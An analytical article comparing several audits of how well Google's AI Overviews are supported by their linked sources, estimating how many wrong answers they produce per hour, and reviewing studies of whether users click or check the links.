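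But some manipulation evidently still works. Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Google's John Mueller discussed tactics such as these lists in an October 2026 interview and said Google's systems would eventually catch up. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI responses in Search. PPC Land (2026) dates that wording to May 15 and describes it as a clarification of existing rules.

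Better spam detection might not have caught Love's posts. The policy covers tricks for making content prominent in Search, whereas Love was allegedly trying to deceive the women who looked at his profiles. Better detection also wouldn't help with the Marley, Yo-Yo Ma and Hogan errors, because nobody had tried to fool Google in those cases.

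## Do other audits agree?

Researchers at American universities published two larger audits of AI Overviews in October 2026. Like Oumi, they compared the overviews with the linked pages, but they used different questions and different AI judges. One audit found that 11% of claims were unsupported, and the other found that about half were. Neither used SimpleQA's questions, so they can't confirm or contradict the 91% accuracy figure.

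### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis studied searches that people were really making. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their software collected popular searches from Google Trends in 19 categories and entered them into Google from a fresh browser. It ran 55,393 searches and captured 7,583 overviews. Sports accounted for 51% of the searches and 37% of the overviews, so the sample doesn't represent everything people look up.

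Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, did the checking in two steps. It first split each overview into single facts. It then compared each fact with the full text of all the pages the overview linked to, and chose one of five labels:

| Label | What the linked pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim, stated directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The claim, in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
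| Ambiguous | Conflicting information about the claim | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Information that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The first two labels count as supported and the other three as unsupported, which makes 11.0% of the 98,020 claims unsupported. In one "incorrect" example, an overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the linked pages, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In an "omitted" example, an overview named AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, which may well be true, but no linked page mentioned AXS.

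Xu and colleagues could check 7,491 of the overviews, and 41.9% of those had no unsupported claims. If the unsupported claims had been spread at random across overviews with 13 claims each, only about 22% would have had none. Most overviews had few or none, but in 2.7%, fewer than half of the claims were supported.

Two people relabelled 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favourable. Grok was less reliable at extracting the claims. In a sample of 100 overviews, it missed 273 facts, about one in six, and the audit never tested them.

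The 11% is probably somewhat too high for these searches, because the software didn't collect text from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites. Those sites accounted for 14% of the links, and a claim that came from an Instagram post would look unsupported. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated a minimum unsupported share of about 5.3%. They assumed that whenever an overview linked to one of these sites, the uncollected page supported every claim that Grok had labelled incorrect or omitted.

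This floor seems too low. If an Instagram post supports a claim but another linked page contradicts it, the claim is still unsupported under the audit's rules. The floor would be about 6.7% if only the claims missing from the collected pages were reclassified as supported, and even that assumes that every uncollected page contained the missing information.

Weather searches also made Google look worse than it was. The linked pages supported only 48% of claims in the Climate category, mostly because the forecasts had changed by the time the software visited the pages. This has little effect on the total, since only 128 overviews were in that category.

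When a search trended again on a later day and both days produced an overview, the wording matched exactly in only 0.06% of cases. But the averages were much steadier. Giving each distinct search equal weight, however often it recurred, changed the supported share by 0.14 percentage points.

### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, each with marking criteria written by doctors. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, and Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

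Agnoli and colleagues checked the sources with the public version of HallOumi. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and gave the model only the pages that Google had linked beside it. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, but the researchers could score only 12,175. Another 21% were factual but had no link. The rest were mostly headings and conversational text, along with statements whose linked pages the software couldn't read.

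HallOumi labeled 47.1% of the scorable statements as supported. Human coders then checked 100 statements and agreed with its labels on 81. HallOumi flagged 16 of the 67 statements that the coders considered supported, or 24%, and these made up 16 of the 19 disagreements. It also flagged 30 of the 33 statements that the coders considered unsupported, or 91%.

These rates can go into the earlier formula for correcting a judge, in which *u* is the true unsupported share:

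0.529 = 0.91 × *u* + 0.24 × (1 − *u*)

Solving it gives *u* = 43%, so the corrected supported share is about 57%. Agnoli and colleagues report 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 human judgements.

#### What the doctors' criteria showed

A second AI judge, GPT-4.1, graded the overviews against 41,180 of the doctors' criteria. An overview gained points for including what the doctors wanted and lost points for including what they wanted left out. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

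Missing content caused 89% of the lost accuracy points, and errors in what the overviews included caused the other 11%, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the answers were wrong. The doctors had also written their criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be somewhat longer than overviews.

The result about specific errors is more worrying. For 2,065 of the graded overviews, the doctors had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. One of these errors was to recommend checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Of the 2,065 overviews, 22.2% made such a claim. That is about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded.

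GPT-4.1 also checked 861 overviews for any factually incorrect information and passed 93.4% of them. But among the passing overviews for which a doctor had described a specific error to avoid, 28% had made that error. GPT-4.1 was evidently much better at finding a mistake when a doctor had already described it. Audits that only ask a model whether an answer contains errors may therefore miss many of them.

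Google's overviews directed the user to medical care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of the 413 conversations that called for an emergency referral.

#### Did better-supported answers score higher?

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's links supported it and its combined score for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01, where 1 is perfect). Overviews without links scored about the same as those with links (40.4% and 39.2%). Gemini may have written many of the answers mainly from its training data, or Google may have found the links afterwards. The audit's results fit either explanation.

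The audit's methods could also have hidden a relationship between the score and the support rate. An overview loses points mostly for leaving things out, and a link can't support what was left out. HallOumi's labels differed from the coders' on about one statement in five, and a typical overview had only about four scorable statements, so each overview's support rate was a rough estimate. On short, single questions the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06.

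Oumi's figures did suggest a modest relationship between support and accuracy, since the links supported a smaller share of the claims in the wrong answers. But a reader could not safely infer in either audit that a well-supported overview was right.

### Why do the rates run from 11% to about half?

The three tests used the same basic method, but they differed in nearly every detail:

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
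|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short facts from SimpleQA | Trending searches | Long health questions |
| Date | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Overviews | 1,609 | 7,491 | 3,474 |
| Claims checked | 4,876 | 98,020 | 12,175 |
| What counts as a claim | A sentence | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Claims per overview | About 3 | About 13 | About 4 |
| Text given to the judge | Linked passages | All linked pages in full | Pages linked beside the claim |
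| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | Public HallOumi |
| Human check | 25 overviews | 100 verdicts | 100 statements |
| Claims unsupported | 33% | 11% | 53%, or 43% corrected |
| Overviews fully supported | 43% of correct ones | 42% | Not reported |

Health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' audit, with 94.8% of claims supported, so the difficulty of health questions may not explain the high rate in the Northwestern audit. Xu and colleagues' sample had only 74 health overviews, and a trending health topic may be simpler than a patient's question about their own symptoms. Still, a gap of nearly 40 points on the same broad subject suggests that the audits' methods strongly affect their results.

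The audits treated advice differently. Xu and colleagues instructed Grok to extract only checkable facts and leave out recommendations. In the Oumi audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the linked pages gave that instruction. HallOumi counted this as an unsupported statement, whereas Grok should have skipped it under Xu and colleagues' rules. Health answers contain a lot of such advice, and it is often the part readers act on.

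Question length seems to matter less. When Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer, HallOumi's supported share rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. The share was 52.2% for the questions with the fewest marking criteria and 46.3% for those with the most.

The audits also looked for support in different places. Suppose an overview has eight links, and the page that supports its second paragraph is linked beside its fifth. Grok would count the second paragraph as supported because it checked all eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues' version of HallOumi would not, because it checked only the pages linked beside that paragraph. Their rule fits how a reader would use the links, since few people would search eight pages to verify one sentence. Oumi restricted the text differently, giving its judge only the linked passages.

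#### The size of a claim

The choice of what to count as a claim could explain much of the gap between Oumi's 33% and the 11% for trending searches. Suppose each fact has an 89% chance of being supported, and a sentence contains four facts. If one missing fact is enough to fail the sentence, and the facts are independent, then:

share of sentences fully supported = 0.89⁴ = 63%

That is close to Oumi's 67%, even though the text and its sources are the same. Nobody has published how many facts Oumi's sentences contained, so this only shows that the effect could be large enough.

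Agnoli and colleagues judged paragraphs, an even bigger unit, but used a more lenient rule. A paragraph passed if HallOumi found support for at least half of its factual sentences. Their pass rate would probably have been even lower if every sentence had needed support.

The share of overviews that are fully supported avoids this problem, because an overview with one unsupported detail fails however the auditor divides the text. Oumi's figure on this measure, 43%, is close to the 42% that Xu and colleagues found, but it covers only overviews that answered correctly. For all of Oumi's overviews, the share must lie between 39% and 48%, depending on how many of the wrong answers were fully supported, and that range includes 42%.

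The match is still partly luck. The overviews for trending searches seem to have contained more facts that could fail, but the judge that checked them read whole pages, which gave each fact a better chance of passing.

### How strict was Oumi's judge?

The human check at Northwestern is the best outside evidence about the HallOumi family of models, and it raises a serious doubt about Oumi's grounding figures. If HallOumi++ made mistakes as often as the public model did in that check, Oumi's 33% figure for unsupported claims would fall to about 14%, close to the 11% for trending searches. The error rates are based on so few human judgements that the corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to about 25%.

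The effect on whole answers would be greater. If a judge wrongly flagged 24% of supported claims and its mistakes were independent, it would pass a fully supported answer with three claims only 44% of the time. Oumi's judge passed 43% of the correct answers, so a judge as strict as the public HallOumi could have produced most of the headline result by itself.

HallOumi++ was probably more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues describe their classifier as the one behind Oumi's results, but Webb says Oumi used the newer, unreleased model. The Northwestern team also ran a compressed copy of the public model on a consumer graphics card and tested it on paragraphs of medical advice, which are probably harder to check than sentences about dates and names.

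Oumi's hand check supports the same conclusion. A judge as strict as the public model would probably have wrongly flagged around 15 of the roughly 75 claims in the sample, but Oumi's reviewers apparently found only about two mistakes. Chance can't easily explain a difference that large. The main reservation is that Oumi's staff were checking verdicts from their own company's model, and people who see a verdict first may tend to accept it.

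The trending-search audit found that 58% of overviews contain something unsupported. It is better evidence than Oumi's audit that the share is over half, because its judge did well in a larger human check and had the full text of each page. The figure would be lower if the uncollected social media pages supported some of the claims, and higher if some of the facts that Grok failed to extract were unsupported. The evidence is probably only precise enough to say "about half".

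### Smaller audits on sensitive subjects

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had people grade the answers instead of AI judges. In April 2025 they submitted 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google. On 322 of the results pages, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, and the two were inconsistent on about a third of those pages.

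Most of these conflicts involved numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts. Flat contradictions were rare (about 2%) but could be dangerous. In one case, the overview and the snippet gave conflicting advice about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, which carries a risk of listeria infection and miscarriage. The coders didn't decide which answer was right, so the one-third figure is not an error rate for overviews.

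The overviews suggested consulting a medical professional 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the snippets. These figures are hard to interpret because many questions about babies don't call for a doctor, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for when such advice is needed.

They also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but left hidden in the code of results pages. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible overviews, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's filters evidently stop some bad answers, which an audit of visible overviews can't measure.

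*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents a study by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam. For a week in January 2026, they collected results on "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather programme, and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists see as a plot to monitor and control residents.

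Overviews generally rejected the conspiracy theories, but often just called them misinformation without explaining why they were false. The results were worse for 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One overview linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon. The ordinary search results also linked to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

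Searches that suggested the user already believed the theory, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced noticeably different overviews from neutral searches. A Google spokesperson told the news site The Conversation that overviews, like traditional search, are meant to match web content to the words in a search, and that the vast majority of overviews provide accurate information.

Hu and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in pregnancy advice. They compared answers to neutral, positive and negative versions of 118 questions, asking, for example, whether something is "safe" or "unsafe". The wording had no statistically significant effect on whether the answer leaned positive or negative. The results may differ because hospitals and governments publish a lot of pregnancy advice, while a phrase from a conspiracy theory may mostly match pages written by people who believe the theory.

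Google's AI also answers yes or no to some questions that have no settled answer. In their December 2025 audit, Grossman and colleagues used 1,000 debate questions on subjects such as restricting meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the resulting overviews opened with the equivalent of a yes or a no, although some of these presented both sides further down.

### Are the linked pages better than ordinary results?

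Researchers disagree about whether overviews rely on better or worse sources than ordinary search. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo analysed 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025, using credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. They found that AI search cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility ones than traditional search.

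Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion at first. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.00, The New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Across the whole first page of results, the overviews' links were clearly more credible on average. But the advantage disappeared when they compared the overviews with only the top results:

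| Ordinary results included | Overview's links | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The overviews' average changes slightly between rows because each row includes only searches with rated links on both sides. The average for ordinary results changes much more. Their first pages averaged about 32 links, half of them to social media, video and forum sites, compared with 14% of the overviews' links. Overviews therefore look good compared with the full first page, but slightly worse compared with the top few results.

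This resolves most of the apparent conflict with the Northwestern audit, which compared the overviews' sources with the top five results. Using two checklists for health websites, Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in the overviews did worse on four of six measures. For example, 59% of those pages came from an identifiable medical expert or a recognised institution, compared with 64% of the ordinary results. They suggest that the two audits' results differ partly because Xu and colleagues rated whole websites rather than pages. But ordinary search has a small advantage in both audits when the comparison is with the top five results.

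Some of that advantage comes from hospitals. Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary health results and 4.7% of the overviews' links. The commercial site WebMD supplied 1.4% of the results and 2.0% of the links.

The pregnancy audit also fits this pattern. Hu and colleagues compared the overviews with the full list of ordinary links, usually about ten, and rated the sites that appeared most often. Low-credibility sites, mainly shops and social media, made up 17% of the overviews' sources and 35% of the ordinary links.

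The finding by Aral and colleagues is harder to reconcile. Their choice of ratings doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues repeated their own whole-page comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings and the overviews still came out ahead. But a second set of ratings showed only a tiny advantage for overviews, and a score based on links between news sites showed no significant difference. The choice of searches and the number of ordinary links in the comparison are more likely explanations.

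Aral and colleagues also found that AI search favours the 1,000 most visited websites. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cite the top 1,000 slightly less often than ordinary search does (36.5% of the time versus 37.8%), but the two teams used different lists of popular sites and different searches. On searches about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found questionable ratings for 11.4% of the overviews' sources and 10.6% of ordinary search's sources, though only about half of the sources had a rating.

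Averages like these don't show which source an overview followed. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua hours before it took place, and the overview said Paul had won. Only one of the several sources it linked to, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

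## How many wrong answers does Google give an hour?

The Times based its estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour on Google's search volume and Oumi's error rate. A count of wrong answers also needs the activation rate, the share of searches for which Google shows an overview:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × activation rate × error rate

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour, or 860,000 a minute. These figures fit the article's "tens of millions" an hour and "hundreds of thousands" a minute.

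But many searches don't produce an overview, and the article, as The Star reprinted it, doesn't say what share do. Ortiz pointed out that this makes the total hard to pin down. If 39% of searches produced an overview, the total would be 20 million an hour, which still counts as tens of millions. The Times's phrase is therefore correct if the real share is around 40% or more and the 9% error rate is right.

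### How often does an overview appear?

How often Google shows an AI Overview depends heavily on the search. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of trending searches overall, 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches, which implies that only about 8% of their searches were questions. The researchers suggest that people with less search experience may see more overviews because they are more likely to type a full question. Agnoli and colleagues got an overview for 96.4% of their health questions.

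Neither overall figure is a good estimate for Google as a whole, because half of the trending searches were about sports and few people type a 44-word question about their symptoms. The best figures for all searches come from companies that sell search data. In July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported a rate of 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. Similarweb's figure had been 15% about a year earlier, according to Ammon News' *Google's AI search is rapidly becoming the default, new data shows* (2026).

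One news report, *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026), did include an activation rate. Chandler assumed 50% and calculated 225 billion wrong answers a year, or 616.4 million a day. Chandler gives no source for the 50%, but it turned out to be close to the July figures.

The table shows how much the number of wrong answers depends on the activation rate. All rows use 5 trillion searches a year, and the last column gives the error rate that would produce a million wrong answers an hour.

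| Activation rate | Basis | Overviews an hour | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | Error rate for 1 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Trending searches, March–April 2026 | 78 million | 7 million | 1.3% |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 report | 245 million | 22 million | 0.4% |
| 48% | Semrush, July 2026 report | 274 million | 25 million | 0.4% |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 285 million | 26 million | 0.4% |
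| 100% | An overview on every search | 571 million | 51 million | 0.2% |

If the 9% error rate applies, the best estimate for mid-2026 seems to be 22 to 25 million wrong answers an hour. The phrase "tens of millions" was therefore about right, partly because it is so broad.

#### The rate has kept rising

Newer data suggests that overviews became much more common in the autumn. Paine (2026) reports in *AI Overviews Climb. E-commerce Sites Now Exposed. (UK Data.)* that by November, more than 80% of a million British keywords tracked by the search-data company SISTRIX had an overview. In Germany, the share had just passed 50%. For the keywords of one British retailer, Go Outdoors, the share rose from 21.5% at the end of August to 87.4% on November 9.

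AI Overviews spread even faster on searches for brand names. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that for most of September they appeared for about 27% of the brand keywords the company tracks. The share jumped to 90.5% on September 27 and then stayed above 80%. Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* reports a rise from 46% to 88% for the commercial keywords the company tracks, such as those about reviews and prices.

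These figures are shares of keywords, and each keyword counts once however often people search for it, so they can't be used directly in the formula. But if 80% of all searches now produced an overview, a 9% error rate would mean 41 million wrong answers an hour. To keep the total at 22 million, Google would have had to cut the error rate to about 4.8%.

The number of wrong answers can rise even as overviews become more accurate, if Google shows them on more searches. In October 2025, when Oumi found that 15% of overviews were wrong, Google would have given 22 million wrong answers an hour if overviews had appeared on 26% of searches. Similarweb found them on 15% of searches around June 2025. If the share was still below 26% in October, Google was giving more wrong answers by mid-2026 than before the upgrade to Gemini 3, even though a smaller share of its answers were wrong.

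#### Searches the estimate misses

The figure of 5 trillion is a minimum, because the Times wrote "more than". It may also be out of date. According to SEOPress (2026), Google's Nick Fox said search usage reached a record during the World Cup in July. At 43% activation and a 9% error rate, each extra trillion searches a year would add about 4.4 million wrong answers an hour.

The estimate also leaves out AI Mode, which Oumi didn't test. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data. If AI Mode handled the same share of Google's 571 million searches an hour and were also wrong 9% of the time, it would give another 3.5 million wrong answers an hour.

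### How far can we trust the 9%?

The error rate is the weakest part of the calculation, since SimpleQA's questions differ from what people usually search for. For example, SimpleQA consists entirely of questions, but the activation rates that Xu and colleagues found imply that only about 36% of overviews on trending searches answered a question. Oumi's 9% error rate is very weak evidence about the other 64%, which appeared for searches such as names and short phrases that may not have a single right answer.

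At the trending-search activation rate of 13.7%, an error rate of just 1.3% would still give a million wrong answers an hour, so the total would reach a million even if SimpleQA overstated the real error rate sevenfold. I am fairly confident in "at least a million an hour" and much less confident in "tens of millions", which requires both a high activation rate and an error rate close to Oumi's.

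Errors may also be more common on rare questions. Suppose Google answers 1,000 different questions and gets 90 of them wrong. If people ask every question equally often, 9% of their searches end in a wrong answer. But if they ask each of the other 910 questions ten times as often, only about 1% of searches do. At 43% activation, that would reduce the total from 22 million wrong answers an hour to about 2.4 million. The total could also be higher, because a mistake about a popular subject can reach a huge number of people before Google corrects it.

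### How many people, and how much harm?

The number of wrong answers doesn't measure how many people were misled, because someone may scroll past the overview, already know the answer, or rephrase the same search three times and get the same mistake each time. Nobody outside Google knows how many people read a typical overview.

Google reports that about 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month. At 43% activation, each of them would see an average of 72 overviews a month, of which about six would be wrong. That sounds far less alarming than 22 million wrong answers an hour, but both figures come from the same calculation. At 13.7% activation, each person would see about two wrong overviews a month. These averages still depend on the 9% error rate, and heavy users would see more.

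The total also gives every error the same weight. Wrongly believing that the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987 would not harm most people, but bad advice about a drug could injure someone. No study has measured what share of the wrong answers have serious consequences. If it were only one in a thousand, to pick a number for illustration, 22 million wrong answers an hour would still include 22,000 serious ones.

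Agnoli and colleagues graded AI Overviews on health questions. Where doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. The overviews were also more likely to have no links for readers to check on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). But we can't multiply these percentages by Google's search volume without knowing how many people ask similar questions.

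### How did the number change in the retelling?

Within weeks, news outlets had published totals that differed by a factor of hundreds. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and got more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Popular Science's article *Study* had "millions of wrong answers every hour" in its headline and used a lower search volume, over 4 trillion a year. That volume would give 41 million wrong answers an hour if every search had an overview.

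Other outlets changed the unit of time. The Search Engine Land article gives millions of wrong answers a day in its subheading but keeps tens of millions an hour in its text. "Millions a day" is far too low for any row of the table, since even 7 million an hour is about 170 million a day.

OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, also used the daily figure. It put "factually incorrect or unsupported answers" at about 9–15% of search results. Those are the error rates from Oumi's two rounds, which are shares of overviews, not of search results. The range is also too low to include unsupported answers, since more than half of the correct answers in February had at least one unsupported claim. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, warns that it doesn't represent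 its official views.

Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) inferred from the wrong answers that millions of people were getting inaccurate information. This is very likely true, but Oumi didn't count how many people got wrong answers.

Slashdot's headline had the strongest wording: *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026). Several readers of the site objected that a lie requires an intention to deceive. Another replied that dictionaries also allow the word for unintentional falsehoods. The objection seems right to me here, because most people would take "lies" to mean that Google or its AI was trying to mislead them, and the test provides no evidence of that.

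### Does the scale matter more than the rate?

David Bader, the data scientist Ortiz interviewed, thinks people should worry about the scale rather than the accuracy rate, and called the result "misinformation operating at industrial scale". But this argument would apply to almost any product with billions of users. If AI Overviews appeared on 43% of searches and were 99.9% accurate, they would still give about 245,000 wrong answers an hour, although they would be more reliable than most things people read.

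Google handles so many searches that, if AI Overviews appear on 43% of them, cutting the error rate by one percentage point would prevent about 2.5 million wrong answers an hour. That is a good reason for Google to spend more on accuracy than a small company would. Scale also means that one system at the top of the page can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, whereas readers can compare websites that make separate mistakes. Google tends to generate different answers to the same search, which weakens this effect somewhat.

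Lauren Weinstein, a technology commentator, made the argument about scale on national radio in the United States on April 13, 2026. The next day, Weinstein sent the text, *Script of my national radio report yesterday*, to a privacy mailing list (Weinstein, 2026). In a version posted online, *Why Google Search AI Overviews Are a "Misinformation Machine"*, Weinstein argues that small percentages of Google's users are vast numbers of people. Weinstein adds that the wrong answers are the ones to worry about, because the damage comes from people acting on them.

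That is a sensible way to look for harm, but a poor way to judge whether the overviews do more harm than good. At 91% accuracy, Google gives about ten right answers for every wrong one, and some of the right answers help people who would otherwise have found nothing or believed something false. Weinstein also contrasts the overviews with Google's ordinary results, which people used to trust, but Oumi's test didn't measure whether those results deserved more trust.

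#### The missing comparison

Some of Slashdot's readers made this point. One was sure that an average person using ordinary search would get many more than 10 out of 100 non-trivial questions wrong. Another had just lost a week to a widely recommended forum post about radio equipment, which turned out to be exactly wrong. Neither comment is much evidence about error rates, but a total of 22 million also doesn't show how often people would find wrong answers without the overviews. It implicitly compares the overviews with a world in which nobody finds a wrong answer.

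Some errors in overviews also originate in ordinary web pages. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* describes an overview about the cost of commuting whose figures actually measured the hypothetical wages people lose while travelling. Proof News put part of the blame on publications, and someone who read those publications directly might have made the same mistake.

The number of wrong answers that AI Overviews add is:

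extra wrong answers per hour = overviews per hour × (overview error rate − error rate without the overview)

At 245 million overviews an hour and a 9% error rate, the net effect depends on how often people would have been wrong using only the links. If that rate is 5%, the overviews add about 10 million wrong answers an hour. If it is 15%, they prevent about 15 million. The Chinese test by Liu and colleagues found little difference between overviews and links when both gave a definite answer. If the same were true of Google, the net figure would be near zero.

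Google compares overviews only with featured snippets, and says the two perform "on par", as Tom's Guide's *Can you trust AI Overviews?* puts it. If that is right, replacing a snippet with an overview shouldn't change the number of wrong answers much. But the comparison doesn't cover searches that never had a snippet, where an overview replaces only the reader's own choice of links.

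## Do people check the answers?

People rarely open the links in an AI Overview. In the best-known study, Americans clicked one on about 1% of their visits to results pages with an overview. Experiments with other AI answers suggest that links make people trust an answer more even when they don't open them, and that many people follow a confident wrong answer. There is much less evidence on how often a wrong overview leaves someone with a false belief.

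### How often do people click?

The 1% figure comes from 900 American adults who let researchers record their web browsing in March 2025. The Pew Research Center presented the main results that July in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues explain the method in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

The volunteers made 68,879 different searches during the month. In April, the researchers reloaded the same results pages and found an overview for 18% of the searches. They then compared the links on each page with the next web address the volunteer had visited.

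| What the person did next | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the overview | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a website that wasn't on the page. A session counted as ended if the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so some people whose sessions "ended" may only have switched to another program.

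The differences remained when the researchers accounted for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the search. But the difference in clicks was smaller for longer searches, and the difference in ended sessions was much smaller for questions.

According to PPC Land, Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The complaint about the searches seems weak, since the volunteers came from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by home address to represent American adults. But the method does have problems. Google may have shown a different overview in March than in April, or none at all. The researchers also counted only the first three links in each overview, so they missed anyone who expanded the list and opened a later one. And because they saw only web addresses, they couldn't tell a click in the overview from a click on the same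 page in the ordinary results.

People can also check an overview by opening an ordinary result, which is often a better way. Even if every such click was a check, people checked on only about 9% of visits, plus any visits where they searched again to check.

### What happens when the overview disappears?

Pew's data can't show that overviews cause people to click less, because Google decides which searches get one. Agarwal and Sen tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They paid 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome browser extension and recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

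| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%. A June revision of the paper changed the figures to 39.8% and 34.5%, PPC Land reported. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

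Hiding the overviews didn't change how people rated Google. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. Over 95% of them either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

About 28% of searches with an overview in this experiment led to an outside website, compared with 9% of visits in Pew's study. The experiment covered only desktop computers, but Pew would also have missed clicks on links that had left the results page by April. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website, fairly close to the 60% that Agarwal and Sen found across all searches in their ordinary group. Pew's click rates therefore look low, and if Pew undercounted clicks on overview links to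 the same extent, the true rate for those links might be 2% or 3%.

Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. Without an overview, people have to open a page to find the answer, so most of the extra clicks in the hidden group were probably made to find an answer rather than to check one. Search researchers call a search that succeeds without a click "good abandonment." *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking change that made a click-based measure worse while predicted good abandonment improved.

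But Agarwal and Sen didn't test what people had learned, so their result doesn't show whether the overviews left people better or worse informed. Someone who left with the wrong date for the Bob Marley museum would look the same in their data as someone who left with the right one, and both would probably say they were satisfied.

The people who did click don't seem to have checked especially carefully. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports on an updated overview experiment, apparently this one. Visitors spent about as long on a website, and returned to Google about as often, whether or not they had seen an overview first.

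#### The AI Mode group

Agarwal and Sen redirected the other 295 people's searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They averaged 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary group across all searches, and rated Google about a point lower. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to escape AI Mode, so the comparison is no longer properly random. The real dislike was probably stronger, since those who hated AI Mode most had left before the final survey.

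*Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, September 2026) reports the same findings from a study of over 1,000 users. That study is probably the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

### What do people say they do?

People report much more clicking than researchers observe. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults for the marketing agency NP Digital, which Press Gazette reported, 13.3% said they click through from overviews every time, 30.5% often and 41.5% sometimes. If the first group remembered accurately and saw as many overviews as everyone else, their clicks alone would bring the overall click rate to at least 13%.

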